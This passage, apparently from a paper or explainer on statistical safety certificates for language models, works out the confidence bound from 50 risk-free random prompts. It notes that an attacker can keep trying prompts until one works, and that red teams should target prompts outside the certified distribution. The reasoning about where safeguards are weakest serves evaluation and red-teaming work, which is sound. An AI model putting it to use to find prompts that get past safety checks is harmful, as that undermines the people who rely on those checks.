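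All these figures describe a prompt drawn at random from a distribution that the researchers chose, but an attacker can try many prompts and keep the one that works. Even if none of 50 random prompts were risky, up to 5.8% of the distribution could be, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker drawing from the distribution would need about 17 tries on average to find a risky prompt. The certificate does not cover prompts outside the distribution, so a red team has good reason to start with those.
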